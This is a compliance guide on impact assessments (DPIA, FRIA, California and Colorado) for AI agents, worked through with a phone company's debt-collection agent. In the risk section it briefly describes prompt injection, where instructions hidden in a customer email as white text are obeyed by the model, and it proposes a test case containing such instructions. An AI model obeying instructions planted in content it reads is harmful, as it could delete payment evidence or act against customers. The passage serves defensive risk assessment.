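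Providers have much heavier duties than deployers, and a company that becomes a provider will need the original supplier's help. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the supplier to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. A supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk use is exempt. But another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on such help with whoever supplies its model or tools. It is unclear how the exemption fits with that requirement, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until those are published, a company would be wise to sign the agreement before it builds anything.

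### Responsibility stays with the company

The ICO and the AEPD both hold that a company remains responsible for what its agent does, however autonomous the agent is. The AEPD adds that the company cannot pass this responsibility on to its staff. It wants supervisors to have clear but limited responsibilities, which do not replace the company's own duty as controller to design the processing and choose the agent carefully. If a clerk approves the suspension of a customer who had paid by bank transfer, the company is still responsible for the query that missed her payment.

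### Using an agent privately

A customer who uses her own agent to negotiate with the phone company does not have to do an assessment. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes it. The phone company still has to assess its own agent.

The exemption for personal use covers the customer but not the firm that supplies her agent. Recital 18 of the GDPR states that the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal processing. The customer also loses the exemption when she uses the agent for business. If she is a sole trader and uses it to chase clients for unpaid invoices, she is a controller and a deployer.

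The supplier's exact role is unsettled, because a processor acts on a controller's behalf and this customer has no duties as a controller. If the supplier decides what the agent remembers and which services it contacts, it is arguably a controller itself. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidelines, though it notes that compliance questions may arise there too.

Agents that find their own tools raise a similar problem for companies. According to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), outside tools may bring in new processors, independent controllers or even joint controllers, who decide the purposes and means together. If the arrears agent signs up to an address-checking service that nobody at the company has examined, the company has no processor contract with the service and may be unable to tell whose purposes it is serving. The AEPD's solution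 is to limit the agent to an approved list of services.

### When a DPIA is due

Besides the general test of likely high risk, Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases in which a DPIA is always due. The case that matters most for agents, in Article 35(3)(a), has three elements:

- there is a "systematic and extensive evaluation" of personal aspects of people;
- the evaluation is based on automated processing, which includes profiling;
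- decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on the evaluation.

The other two cases are large-scale processing of special categories of data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places.

Article 35(3)(a) does not contain the word "solely", unlike Article 22, and the European regulators' WP251 guidelines conclude that it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. A phone company that has a trained clerk decide every suspension may fall outside Article 22's prohibition, but it must still carry out a DPIA if the clerk bases her decisions on the agent's evaluation. This makes sense, because a wrong evaluation can mislead even a conscientious clerk.

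For other processing, the regulators' 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, known as WP248, list nine signs of high risk:

1. evaluating or scoring people;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data;
5. processing on a large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets;
7. data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees;
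8. innovative technology, or a new use of existing technology;
9. processing that itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract.

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of the criteria needs a DPIA, though meeting one can be enough. A controller whose processing meets two may still conclude that the risk is not high, but it has to record its reasons. The rule can apply even to agents that make no significant decisions. An agent that only sent reminders to 12,000 people a month would probably meet the criteria on scale and innovative technology. The company could reasonably argue that reminders are low-risk, but it would have to document that argument.

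The UK has kept the same test. The ICO also publishes a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and the list includes decisions about access to a service that rely to any extent on automated decision-making.

The company normally keeps its DPIA and does not send it to anyone. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend that by six weeks in complex cases.

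### Adding an agent to existing processing

Many companies will give an agent a job that staff or older software already does. The AEPD considers that this changes at least the nature of the processing, so the controller must carry out a new risk management cycle. That may or may not lead to a new DPIA. If the processing already has a DPIA, the controller should review it.

The new cycle is necessary even if the agent handles the same data as before. In the AEPD's example, an agent replaces the administrator who booked an organisation's travel and uses the same outside services. If the data processing is identical, the organisation needs no new lawful basis. But the agent makes different mistakes from the administrator, and the old assessment didn't cover them.

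Osborne Clarke observes that projects that companies internally call improvements to an existing product may need a much deeper review. The phone company might have sent automatic reminders for years, with a DPIA that covers them. When it lets the same system read customers' replies and offer instalments, it introduces a new way of making decisions about people, even if the project plan calls the change an upgrade. The company can catch such changes by requiring a review whenever an agent gains a new tool, a new source of data or permission to act without asking.

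### One EU list instead of many

Each EU member state's data protection authority must publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that does not. A company that runs one agent in several of these countries has to check the lists in each of them.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR would replace the national lists with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that needs a DPIA and one of processing that does not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, would draft the lists and a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which made the July amendments to the AI Act and is already law.

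The change would make the rules easier to follow, but each entry would have wider effects. An EU-wide exemption for, say, customer service software could spare thousands of companies an assessment, including some whose software has since become an agent. The general test and the three fixed cases would remain, so the arrears agent would still need a DPIA. The national lists apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

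### California's risk assessment

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Section 7150 of the state's regulations requires a risk assessment for six activities:

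- selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising;
- processing sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for employers;
- using ADMT for a significant decision;
- using automated processing to infer traits of applicants, students or workers from systematic observation of them;
- using it to infer people's traits from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic;
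- processing personal information in order to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train certain technologies that identify or profile people physically.

Under the third trigger, a company does not need an assessment if its clerks decide every payment plan in a way that meets the state's test for human involvement, because it is then not using ADMT. It may still need one under another trigger, for example if the agent analyses what customers write about their health. In the EU, the company would still need a DPIA under Article 35(3)(a).

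The duty to assess has applied since 1 January 2026, a year before the ADMT duties. A business must finish the assessment before it starts the activity. If the activity began before 2026 and has continued, the business has until 31 December 2027. It must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as one that creates a new harm or weakens a safeguard.

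Businesses must also report to the CPPA. The report on assessments made in 2026 and 2027 is due by 1 April 2028. For assessments made in later years, the report is due by 1 April of the following year. It states how many assessments the business made, for which activities, and which kinds of personal information they covered. A member of executive management who is directly responsible for the assessments must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out and that the information is correct. The business has to submit the assessments themselves only if the CPPA or the state's attorney general asks for them, and it then has 30 days to do so.

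### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas with high-risk uses, including biometrics, education, employment and the courts. The entry that could apply to the phone company is point 5(b), which covers AI systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret creditworthiness scoring broadly. They define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit, and a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. They count telecommunications as an essential private service, so a system that scores people to decide whether they can have a phone contract is high-risk. The draft excludes systems used only for internal monitoring of a lender's exposure after it has granted credit.

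The arrears agent falls between these examples. When a customer writes that her employer has cut her hours and the agent works out whether she can keep up three instalments, it is evaluating her ability to pay. Its conclusion affects whether she keeps her phone service, which goes well beyond internal monitoring. The agent is therefore probably high-risk under the draft guidelines, although the company could argue that she already has a contract and that it is only managing a debt. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

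Companies cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among components. The draft treats linked components, including those of an agentic system, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a person to the process does not avoid the classification either, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Under the draft, a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for a decision.

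### What deployers must do

Article 26 lists the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. As well as assigning competent people to oversee the system, the phone company would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
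- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell people that a high-risk system is making decisions about them or helping to make them.

It must also use the information that the provider supplies when it carries out a DPIA.

Article 27 requires an FRIA from fewer deployers. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other private companies need one only if they use AI to assess creditworthiness (point 5(b)) or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk system therefore doesn't need an FRIA, although it will usually need a DPIA. The phone company would need an FRIA because of point 5(b).

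The deployer must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system, keep it up to date, and send the results to the national market surveillance authority on a template from the EU's AI Office. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. Since the July amendments, it may also refer to its DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, systems already in use when the duties start are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as substantial modification, but the Act defines that term separately and it may not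 mean the same thing.

An agent will probably lose this relief sooner than older software would, because companies often replace an agent's underlying model or add tools. Giving the agent a tool that scores customers would probably be a significant change in design, while moving to a newer version of the same model might not be. A company that plans to rely on the relief should keep a dated record of the agent's design on 1 December 2027, so that it can later show that the design has not changed significantly.

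### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

The old law would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments every year. The duties Zweifel-Keegan describes in the new law are owed directly to consumers. A deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. If the outcome is adverse, it must explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell the person how to correct wrong data. The law has no size threshold, applies to nonprofits, and covers insurance and essential government services as well as the five areas on California's list.

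Colorado's law also covers systems that only "guide" or "assist" a decision, if their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company whose clerk carefully reviews every payment plan might fall outside California's ADMT rules but still be subject to Colorado's.

The details are not final. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft keeps the January start date. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that does not bind it later. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reports that enforcement is suspended after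 the AI company xAI sued in April. But that lawsuit challenged the old law, and Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the start date in late November, so companies should prepare for that date.

Colorado's general privacy law separately requires a data protection assessment before processing that presents a heightened risk of harm. Such processing can include profiling that might foreseeably treat people unfairly or harm them financially. The attorney general can ask to see the assessment.

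### The assessments side by side

| Assessment | Trigger | Who owes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (EU and UK) | Likely high risk, including significant decisions based on automated evaluation | Controller | Before processing starts | Nobody, unless a high risk remains; then the data protection authority |
| Risk assessment (California) | Any of six activities, including ADMT for significant decisions | Business above a CCPA threshold | Before the activity starts; 31 December 2027 if it began before 2026 | CPPA gets a summary and attestation, by 1 April 2028 for 2026 and 2027; full text on request |
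| FRIA (EU) | Most Annex III uses by public bodies and public-service providers; credit assessment and life or health insurance by anyone | Deployer | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Market surveillance authority |
| Data protection assessment (Colorado) | Heightened risk of harm, including some profiling | Controller | Before processing starts | Attorney general, on request |

### What the arrears agent needs

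If the phone company launches the agent in February 2027, it needs a DPIA before then in the EU and the UK. The agent systematically evaluates customers' payment behaviour and the company suspends customers based on the results, so Article 35(3)(a) applies whether or not a clerk approves each suspension. The agent also meets at least five of the nine criteria: evaluation, significant decisions, scale, innovative technology, and preventing people from using a service. Article 35 allows one assessment for similar operations with similar risks, so a single DPIA can cover the reminders, payment plans, credit reports and suspensions.

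The EU company would not have to complete an FRIA at launch. Because the agent would already be in service on 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to it only after a significant change in its design. If the company added a tool in 2028 that ranked customers by how likely they were to pay, it would probably have to complete an FRIA before using the new version. It would also take on the provider's duties at that point, because it built the agent itself.

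A company that launched in January 2028 would have all of these duties from the start, unless it removed the feature that makes the agent high-risk. If the agent offered the same three instalments to everyone who asked, it would not need to judge anyone's ability to pay, and the case for calling it high-risk would be much weaker. The company would have no refusals to explain, but it would lose some money on customers who were never going to pay.

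In California, the payment plans require a risk assessment before the February launch, unless clerks genuinely decide each one. The 240 suspensions do not trigger an assessment by themselves. But some customers will explain that they are behind on their bills because they are ill, and an agent that takes this into account is processing sensitive information, whatever it decides. The assessment should therefore cover how the agent reads customers' messages. If the company finishes the assessment in January 2027, an executive must attest to it by 1 April 2028.

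## Carrying out the impact assessment for an agent

The phone company has to finish its DPIA before the arrears agent handles a single account. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, lists the four minimum contents that Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the company relies on;
- an assessment of necessity and proportionality;
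- an assessment of the risks to people;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

The law prescribes no format, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has drafted a template. Version 1.0 of the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a consultation draft adopted on 10 March. The consultation ran until 9 June, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). National authorities were then due to start adopting the template, either as their only form or as a model for their own. The EDPB encouraged companies to use the draft in the meantime, but a company starting now should check for a later version.

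Companies may analyse risk by any method and record the results in the template, according to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). The UK GDPR requires a DPIA to contain the same four things, so UK companies can use the template too. A Californian business can also reuse a DPIA as its risk assessment if it adds whatever the state requires that the DPIA lacks.

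### Describe the processing

The description covers the purposes, the data, and what happens to the data from collection to deletion. The ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly, to cover anything it might do. "Managing customer accounts" would cover almost everything the phone company does. "Recovering overdue phone bills" is narrow enough to make clear that the agent may not use a customer's money troubles to sell her a cheaper tariff. California's regulations also do not allow purposes stated in generic terms.

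Because an agent chooses its own steps, the company has to describe what the agent can access, rather than list the steps in order as it could with older software.

| Part | What to record | In the arrears agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What each tool can read, change and send, and who receives it | Billing queries, email, credit bureau reports, network orders |
| Memory | What the agent stores, for how long, and which later cases can retrieve it | Notes on each case, including what the customer wrote |
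| Logs | What each component and supplier records, and who can read it | Messages sent to the model, database queries, suspension orders |
| Credentials | Whose account the agent uses, what the account permits and when it expires | Machine accounts for billing, the bureau and the network |

The AEPD points out that every tool call is a partial output, which may carry personal data outside the company without any user seeing it. A diagram that shows only the customer's message and the agent's reply would therefore miss most of the data flows. For example, when the agent uses an outside model to interpret the customer's email, the model's supplier receives the whole email.

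Logs need their own entry in the assessment because they can both protect people and expose them. They let the company trace a wrong suspension to the query that caused it. But if a supplier's model does several jobs for the company, the supplier may collect messages from all of them in one log. The AEPD suggests that a model shared in this way should record only the source and type of each request. The company can then keep the contents in a separate log for each job.

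The list of data has to include what customers volunteer, such as an illness that explains their arrears, and what the agent could infer. The template has a field for the quality requirements of each item of data, which is easy to leave blank. For payment history, the requirement might be that the records cover every payment method and are no more than a day old. Writing this down and checking it before launch would reveal that the agent's query leaves out bank transfers.

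In California, the assessment also covers the ADMT's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the business uses the output to make the decision. One assumption to record here is that a customer with no payment in the billing database has not paid.

### Test necessity and proportionality

The EDPB wants evidence that the processing achieves its purpose and is the least intrusive way to do so. This test resembles the one for the contract exception in Article 22, but it applies to all of the processing, including what the agent reads and stores.

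The phone company has at least two alternatives to the agent. Clerks could handle the accounts with ordinary software, or the company could offer the same three-instalment plan to everyone who asks. The second option is less intrusive than the agent because nobody has to judge a customer's circumstances. To justify the agent, the company would need to show that tailored plans achieve something the standard plan doesn't, such as reducing suspensions because fewer customers break their plans. If a comparison found no difference, the company should use the standard plan.

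The company also has to check whether each tool returns more data than the agent needs. In an example from the AEPD, someone wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. They could download the whole list, or ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the arrears agent could read a customer's full payment history, or call a tool that searches every payment channel and returns only the amount still owed. The second option reveals less about the customer and is more likely to give the right amount.

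To assess proportionality, the company weighs the debts it recovers against the harm that suspensions cause even when they are correct. It can often reduce that harm by redesigning the processing. For example, a suspension that blocked outgoing calls but left incoming and emergency calls working would still put pressure on the customer to pay, while letting her hear from an employer or call an ambulance.

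California's regulations require the business to state the benefits of the processing specifically and weigh them against the risks to consumers' privacy. Under the regulations, the goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits.

### Identify the risks to people

The EDPB's template has one table for threats that exist even if everything works as designed and another for deviations from the design, such as software faults, staff mistakes and attacks. The second table must cover at least unauthorised data access, unwanted data changes and data loss. For the arrears agent, cutting off a customer over a real debt belongs in the first table, and cutting off a customer who has already paid belongs in the second.

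The AEPD also recommends LIINE4DU, a checklist of ten kinds of threat. Two of them, inaccuracy and exclusion, cover most of what could go wrong for the phone company's customers. The AEPD's guide describes several weaknesses that are particularly relevant to agents.

An agent can keep everything in one shared memory and decide what to retrieve, or it can have separate memories for each purpose, case and user. With a shared memory, a note about chemotherapy from a customer's debt case could come up when the same agent handles their request for a new handset. A false note does more lasting damage than a false reply because it can affect every later decision about the customer. The agent may also store its own conclusions and later treat them as facts.

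An agent can act differently on the same inputs from one day to the next, which weakens any test carried out before launch. Suppose the agent mishandles a test case in 5% of runs. The company would have a 95% chance of missing the fault in a single run and about a 36% chance of missing it in 20 runs. It would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The AEPD attributes this problem to poor control over models, data sources and settings, and does not think it is inherent in agents. It recommends recording the inputs, intermediate data and randomness settings behind a decision so that the company can replay it.

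An agent with more permissions than its job requires can cause more harm when something goes wrong. The arrears agent has to read balances and enter payment plans. If its billing account can also delete payment records, an error or an attack could destroy the evidence that a customer paid. An attacker doesn't need to break into the system, because any of the 12,000 customers can email the agent. The AEPD describes instructions hidden in an email, for instance as white text on a white background, which the model obeys when it reads the message.

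**Compounding errors.** Because mistakes carry over from one step to the next, the agent's accuracy falls as a task requires more steps.

### Estimate how many people the errors affect

Suppose a case takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that the agent gets all 20 steps right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so roughly 18 cases in 100 contain at least one error. For 99% of cases to have no errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

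This is only a rough guide. Some errors are harmless, such as an awkwardly worded reminder, and a later step may correct others. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A query that leaves out bank transfers fails for every customer who pays that way and may work for everyone else, so the same people are affected repeatedly. One wrong step also makes later steps more likely to be wrong. This makes the failed cases worse but doesn't change the 82%, which requires only that each step be 99% reliable when all the earlier ones were right.

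For the DPIA, the number of wrong acts matters more than the number of flawed cases. If 5% of the month's 840 credit reports and suspensions are wrong, that is 30 wrong reports and 12 wrong suspensions, or 42 wrong acts a month and 504 a year. Each month's errors would affect 42 people, or slightly fewer if some customers suffer both a wrong report and a wrong suspension, as the one who paid by bank transfer did.

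The company cannot work out the 5% from the 18%, because it doesn't know how many flawed cases end in a wrong report or suspension. It has to measure this, for example by comparing a sample of completed cases with bank records and with what the customers actually wrote. Counting complaints would give too low a figure, since some customers won't know the company has reported them.

### Set limits on what the agent can do

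The company can't list every path the agent might take, but it can list what no path may do and have ordinary program code enforce the list. The AEPD's guide describes several kinds of limit, which the phone company could apply as follows:

- **A fixed outline.** Code sets the order of the main stages: remind, wait, offer instalments, wait, escalate. The model handles only the details within each stage, such as interpreting a reply.
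- **An approved list of services.** The agent can call the billing database, email, the bureau and the network, and nothing else.
- **Checks on each order.** The network rejects a suspension unless the account is at least 60 days overdue and the customer has no unanswered message.
- **Checks on each result.** The agent's software rejects a payment search that does not cover every payment channel.
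- **A step limit.** A case that reaches 30 steps stops and goes to a clerk.
- **A circuit breaker.** All suspensions stop if the agent orders 24 in one day, twice the usual number.
- **A way back.** The company can restore a line, cancel a fee and withdraw a report, and has tested that it can.

The circuit breaker guards against failures that affect many customers at once. If the bank's payment data fail to arrive overnight, everyone who paid the day before will look like a debtor. Every one of the resulting orders might pass an individual check, but their total would be obviously wrong.

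A fixed outline also reduces the number of cases with errors. If reliable code handles 12 of the 20 steps and the model handles the other eight with 99% accuracy on each, about 92% of cases will be free of errors, compared with 82% if the model handles all 20.

Like the cap on generous payment plans, these limits do not catch a refusal based on a misread message. The AEPD also warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". The company should be able to name the risk each measure reduces and explain how it knows the measure works.

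The AEPD suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk work or with the agent only observing. The arrears agent could spend a month recommending actions while clerks make the decisions, so that the company can measure the agent's error rate for the first time. A trial on real accounts already involves processing personal data, so the company should complete a first version of the DPIA before the trial begins.

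### Score the risks before and after

The EDPB describes the usual method, which is to multiply likelihood by severity on a scale of two to five levels. The company must define its own levels, and this example uses four.

| Level | Likelihood, as a share of the acts concerned | Severity for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Inconvenience |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | A loss she can make good within days |
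| 3 | 1% to under 10% | A serious loss, or one that lasts for weeks |
| 4 | 10% or more | Danger to life, health or home |

Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 are medium, and 8 or more are high. The EDPB calls the risk under the original plan *inherent* and the risk left after additional measures *residual*. The next table assumes that the original plan was to block all calls.

| Risk | Before | Added measures | After |
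|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who owes money loses her phone service | 4 × 2 = 8, high | Incoming and emergency calls keep working | 4 × 1 = 4, medium |
| The agent suspends a customer who does not owe the money | 3 × 3 = 9, high | The same, plus a query that covers every payment channel | 3 × 2 = 6, medium |
| The agent wrongly reports a customer to the bureau | 3 × 3 = 9, high | A query that covers every payment channel | 3 × 3 = 9, high |
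| A suspended customer cannot call an ambulance | 1 × 4 = 4, medium | Emergency calls keep working | 1 × 4 = 4, medium |
| An illness mentioned in one case surfaces in another | 2 × 3 = 6, medium | A separate memory for each case, deleted when the case closes | 1 × 3 = 3, low |

Wrong suspensions start with a higher severity than correct ones because the customer can't end them by paying what she owes.

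The scores are less exact than they look, because a large drop in errors can leave a score unchanged while a small one lowers it. If the company reran its new query on past cases, it might find that the query would have prevented nine of the 12 wrong suspensions. The rate would fall from 5% to 1.25%, but both rates are in the band for level 3, so the likelihood score would stay the same. Preventing one more wrong suspension would reduce the rate to 0.83% and the likelihood score to 2.

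The likelihood of an error also depends on whether it is measured per decision or over a period. If each suspension has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one of a month's 240 suspensions will almost certainly be wrong. The EDPB accounts for this through *modulating factors*, such as a very large number of people or people in a vulnerable position, which can raise or lower a score.

Multiplication can also give very different harms the same score. After the measures, an inconvenience that happens every time scores 4, and so does a rare failure to reach an ambulance. The EDPB states that a risk may be unacceptable if the consequences are extremely serious, however unlikely they are. In this example, the agent makes 2,880 suspensions a year, so even a likelihood below 0.1% could mean that two people a year can't reach an ambulance. Keeping emergency calls working nearly removes this danger,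 but it can't lower the score because the likelihood was already at the lowest level.

The company that wants to launch the agent also chooses the levels and gives the scores. Scores help people decide which risks to deal with first. They also reveal disagreements, since a colleague who thinks a credit report deserves a 4 for severity has to explain why. The assessment should show the numbers of people affected next to the scores.

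### Decide whether to go ahead

The table leaves out the clerk's review of suspensions and credit reports, although the EU company will probably need that review to comply with Article 22. The company has not yet tested whether its clerks catch errors. The EDPB counts a measure as "implemented" only when it operates in practice and there is evidence that it works as intended. Until the review meets that standard, the company should record it as planned or partially implemented and be cautious about lowering a score because of it.

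The template offers four outcomes: abandon the processing, consult the data protection authority, approve, or approve on conditions. The phone company cannot simply approve, because the risk of wrong credit reports is still high. It could look for more measures, such as a written warning two weeks before each report, so that a customer who has paid can object. It could also launch the agent without the credentials for the bureau's system.

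If the company can't reduce the risk enough and still wants to go ahead, it must consult the authority before it starts the processing. For a launch on 1 February 2027, it would have to submit the request by 7 December 2026 to give the authority its eight weeks to respond, or by 26 October to also allow for the six-week extension. Rijo gives the maximum fine for failing to consult as €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to failing to carry out a required DPIA.

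Conditional approval makes most sense here. The agent could start with reminders and payment plans while clerks handle credit reports. The agent would gain access to the bureau only after the new query, the warnings and the clerks' review had together brought wrong reports below a set level, which the company should write down before it sees the test results.

### Consult and sign off

If the company has a *data protection officer* (DPO), who advises it on data protection and monitors its compliance, it must seek the DPO's advice. The EDPB also wants the company to record what it did with the advice. The AEPD recommends involving the managers responsible for the business process, IT and quality, because an agent changes how the work is done. It also warns that easy-to-use tools tempt unqualified staff to build agents outside the company's usual controls.

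The company must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", and the template has space to explain why if it does not. The phone company could ask a debt advice charity, or customers whose lines it has suspended before. They may know about problems that its records don't show, such as customers being unable to ring to arrange payment because their phone has been cut off.

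A responsible official, such as the chief executive, then formally approves the DPIA. California requires the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved the assessment, except lawyers who gave legal advice. It also requires the business to involve employees whose work includes the processing, which would include the clerks.

### Reopen the assessment when the agent changes

Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes. An agent's risk can change even when the company hasn't changed its own code, because a supplier may replace the model or change its terms without notice.

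| Change | Why it matters | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It may interpret the same message differently | Rerun the tests and recalculate error rates and scores |
| New tool | It may reach new data or affect customers in a new way | The map, the risks and the limits |
| New purpose | The lawful basis and the comparison with alternatives may no longer hold | Most of the assessment, including which memories the agent may use |
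| New permission | Errors that a person or a check used to stop can now take effect | The risks, the scores and the Article 22 analysis |

Not every update needs a full reassessment. The AEPD recommends *golden tests*, a fixed set of cases with known correct results that the company reruns after each change. The phone company's set should include a customer who paid by bank transfer, one who wrote about an illness and one whose email contains hidden instructions. If the results stay within the error rates in the DPIA, a short dated note may be enough. This approach works only if the company controls when updates take effect and can return to the previous version.

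The company should also reopen the assessment when it gets new evidence, even if the agent hasn't changed. If it assumed 12 wrong suspensions a month and finds 20, the risk is higher than the chief executive accepted.

### How weak assessments fail

In March 2026 the AEPD published a €500,000 fine against FC Barcelona for an inadequate DPIA, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. In 2023 the club had asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their records through an online process that compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Its assessment rated 14 of 17 kinds of risk as low and the other three as negligible.

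The AEPD found that the document listed a photograph among the data but not the biometric data that the software extracted from it. The club took face comparison for granted and then asked whether it was proportionate, without properly considering alternatives, even though some members verified their identity in person. The AEPD also found the risk ratings too low for such sensitive data. It concluded that the club's documents "could not be considered as DPIAs by merely having the formal content" the GDPR requires.

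A larger case involved Aena, which operates Spain's airports and had tested facial recognition for passengers. The AEPD fined it €10,043,002 on 6 November 2025, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962*. The law firm CMS reports that Aena's DPIA did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also suspended the processing until Aena completed a proper assessment. A suspension like this could cost a company that depends on its system more than the fine. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that Aena is appealing.

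Aena had produced several versions of its assessment. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*, whose headline misstates the fine, reports that the AEPD found the later versions built on the flawed earlier one instead of correcting it. A company that updates its DPIA each time its agent changes could make the same mistake, because every update will keep any assumptions the company didn't examine in the first version.

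Both cases come from one regulator and concern biometrics, and three complaints led to the Barcelona investigation, so they are not a representative sample and can't be used to estimate how often assessments fail. They do show how assessments fail, and that a regulator will read the reasoning in a DPIA rather than just check that the document exists.

A reader can spot some weaknesses in a DPIA without knowing the system. The consultancy Meta-Sentinel Consulting submitted a partly completed copy of the EDPB template for an algorithm-auditing service. Its conclusion is to approve the processing immediately, and it describes the residual risks as acceptable, but the fields for necessity, proportionality and residual risk are blank. One unfinished example is weak evidence of typical quality, but a reader can check any DPIA for the same gap by seeing whether the conclusion follows from the fields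 before it.

Someone assessing the arrears agent would repeat the Barcelona assessment's omission of biometric data if they listed payment history but left out what customers write about their health. They would also repeat its circular reasoning if they asked whether the agent's tailored plans are proportionate without considering the standard offer of three instalments.

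## Choosing which actions need a human's approval

The impact assessment lists what the phone company's agent can do, the harm each act could cause and an estimate of how often the agent gets it wrong. The company must then decide which acts need a clerk's approval. In the EU, Article 22 probably requires approval for suspensions, because the agent may not order them alone. For many other acts the company can choose, but each approval takes up clerks' time.

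### Levels of autonomy

The AEPD regards an agent's autonomy as a design decision that the controller makes, documents and justifies with evidence for each use of personal data. Its guide lists four levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, based on the user's role. The levels in the two schemes correspond closely.

| AEPD | Feng and colleagues | How a suspension would work |
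|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes, the human operates | Operator | The agent suggests a suspension and the clerk enters the order herself |
| The agent and the human collaborate | Collaborator | The agent searches for payments while the clerk reads the customer's messages |
| The agent operates, the human is consulted or approves | Consultant | The agent asks the clerk whether to suspend or offer new terms |
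| (same level) | Approver | The agent prepares the order and waits for a yes or no |
| The agent operates, the human observes | Observer | The agent suspends the line, and the clerk can only read the log or shut the agent down |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

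Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is separate from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. So a better model is not in itself a reason to remove an approval step. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as risky as one that needs none.

Both scales describe how an agent relates to the people who use it, and neither mentions the customer. They therefore help a company name an approval step but not decide which actions need one.

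### Sorting the acts

The AEPD recommends deciding at the design stage where an agent must stop for a person. Its guide gives four kinds of stopping point:

- high-impact acts, such as editing sensitive data or anything that could create legal liability;
- irreversible acts, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job;
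- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

If the company applied this list literally, a clerk would have to review every reminder, because nobody can recall a sent email. Reviewing 12,000 reminders a month at one minute each would take 200 hours, and the clerk would find very few worth stopping. The company also has to consider how badly a mistake would hurt the customer and how often the agent makes mistakes.

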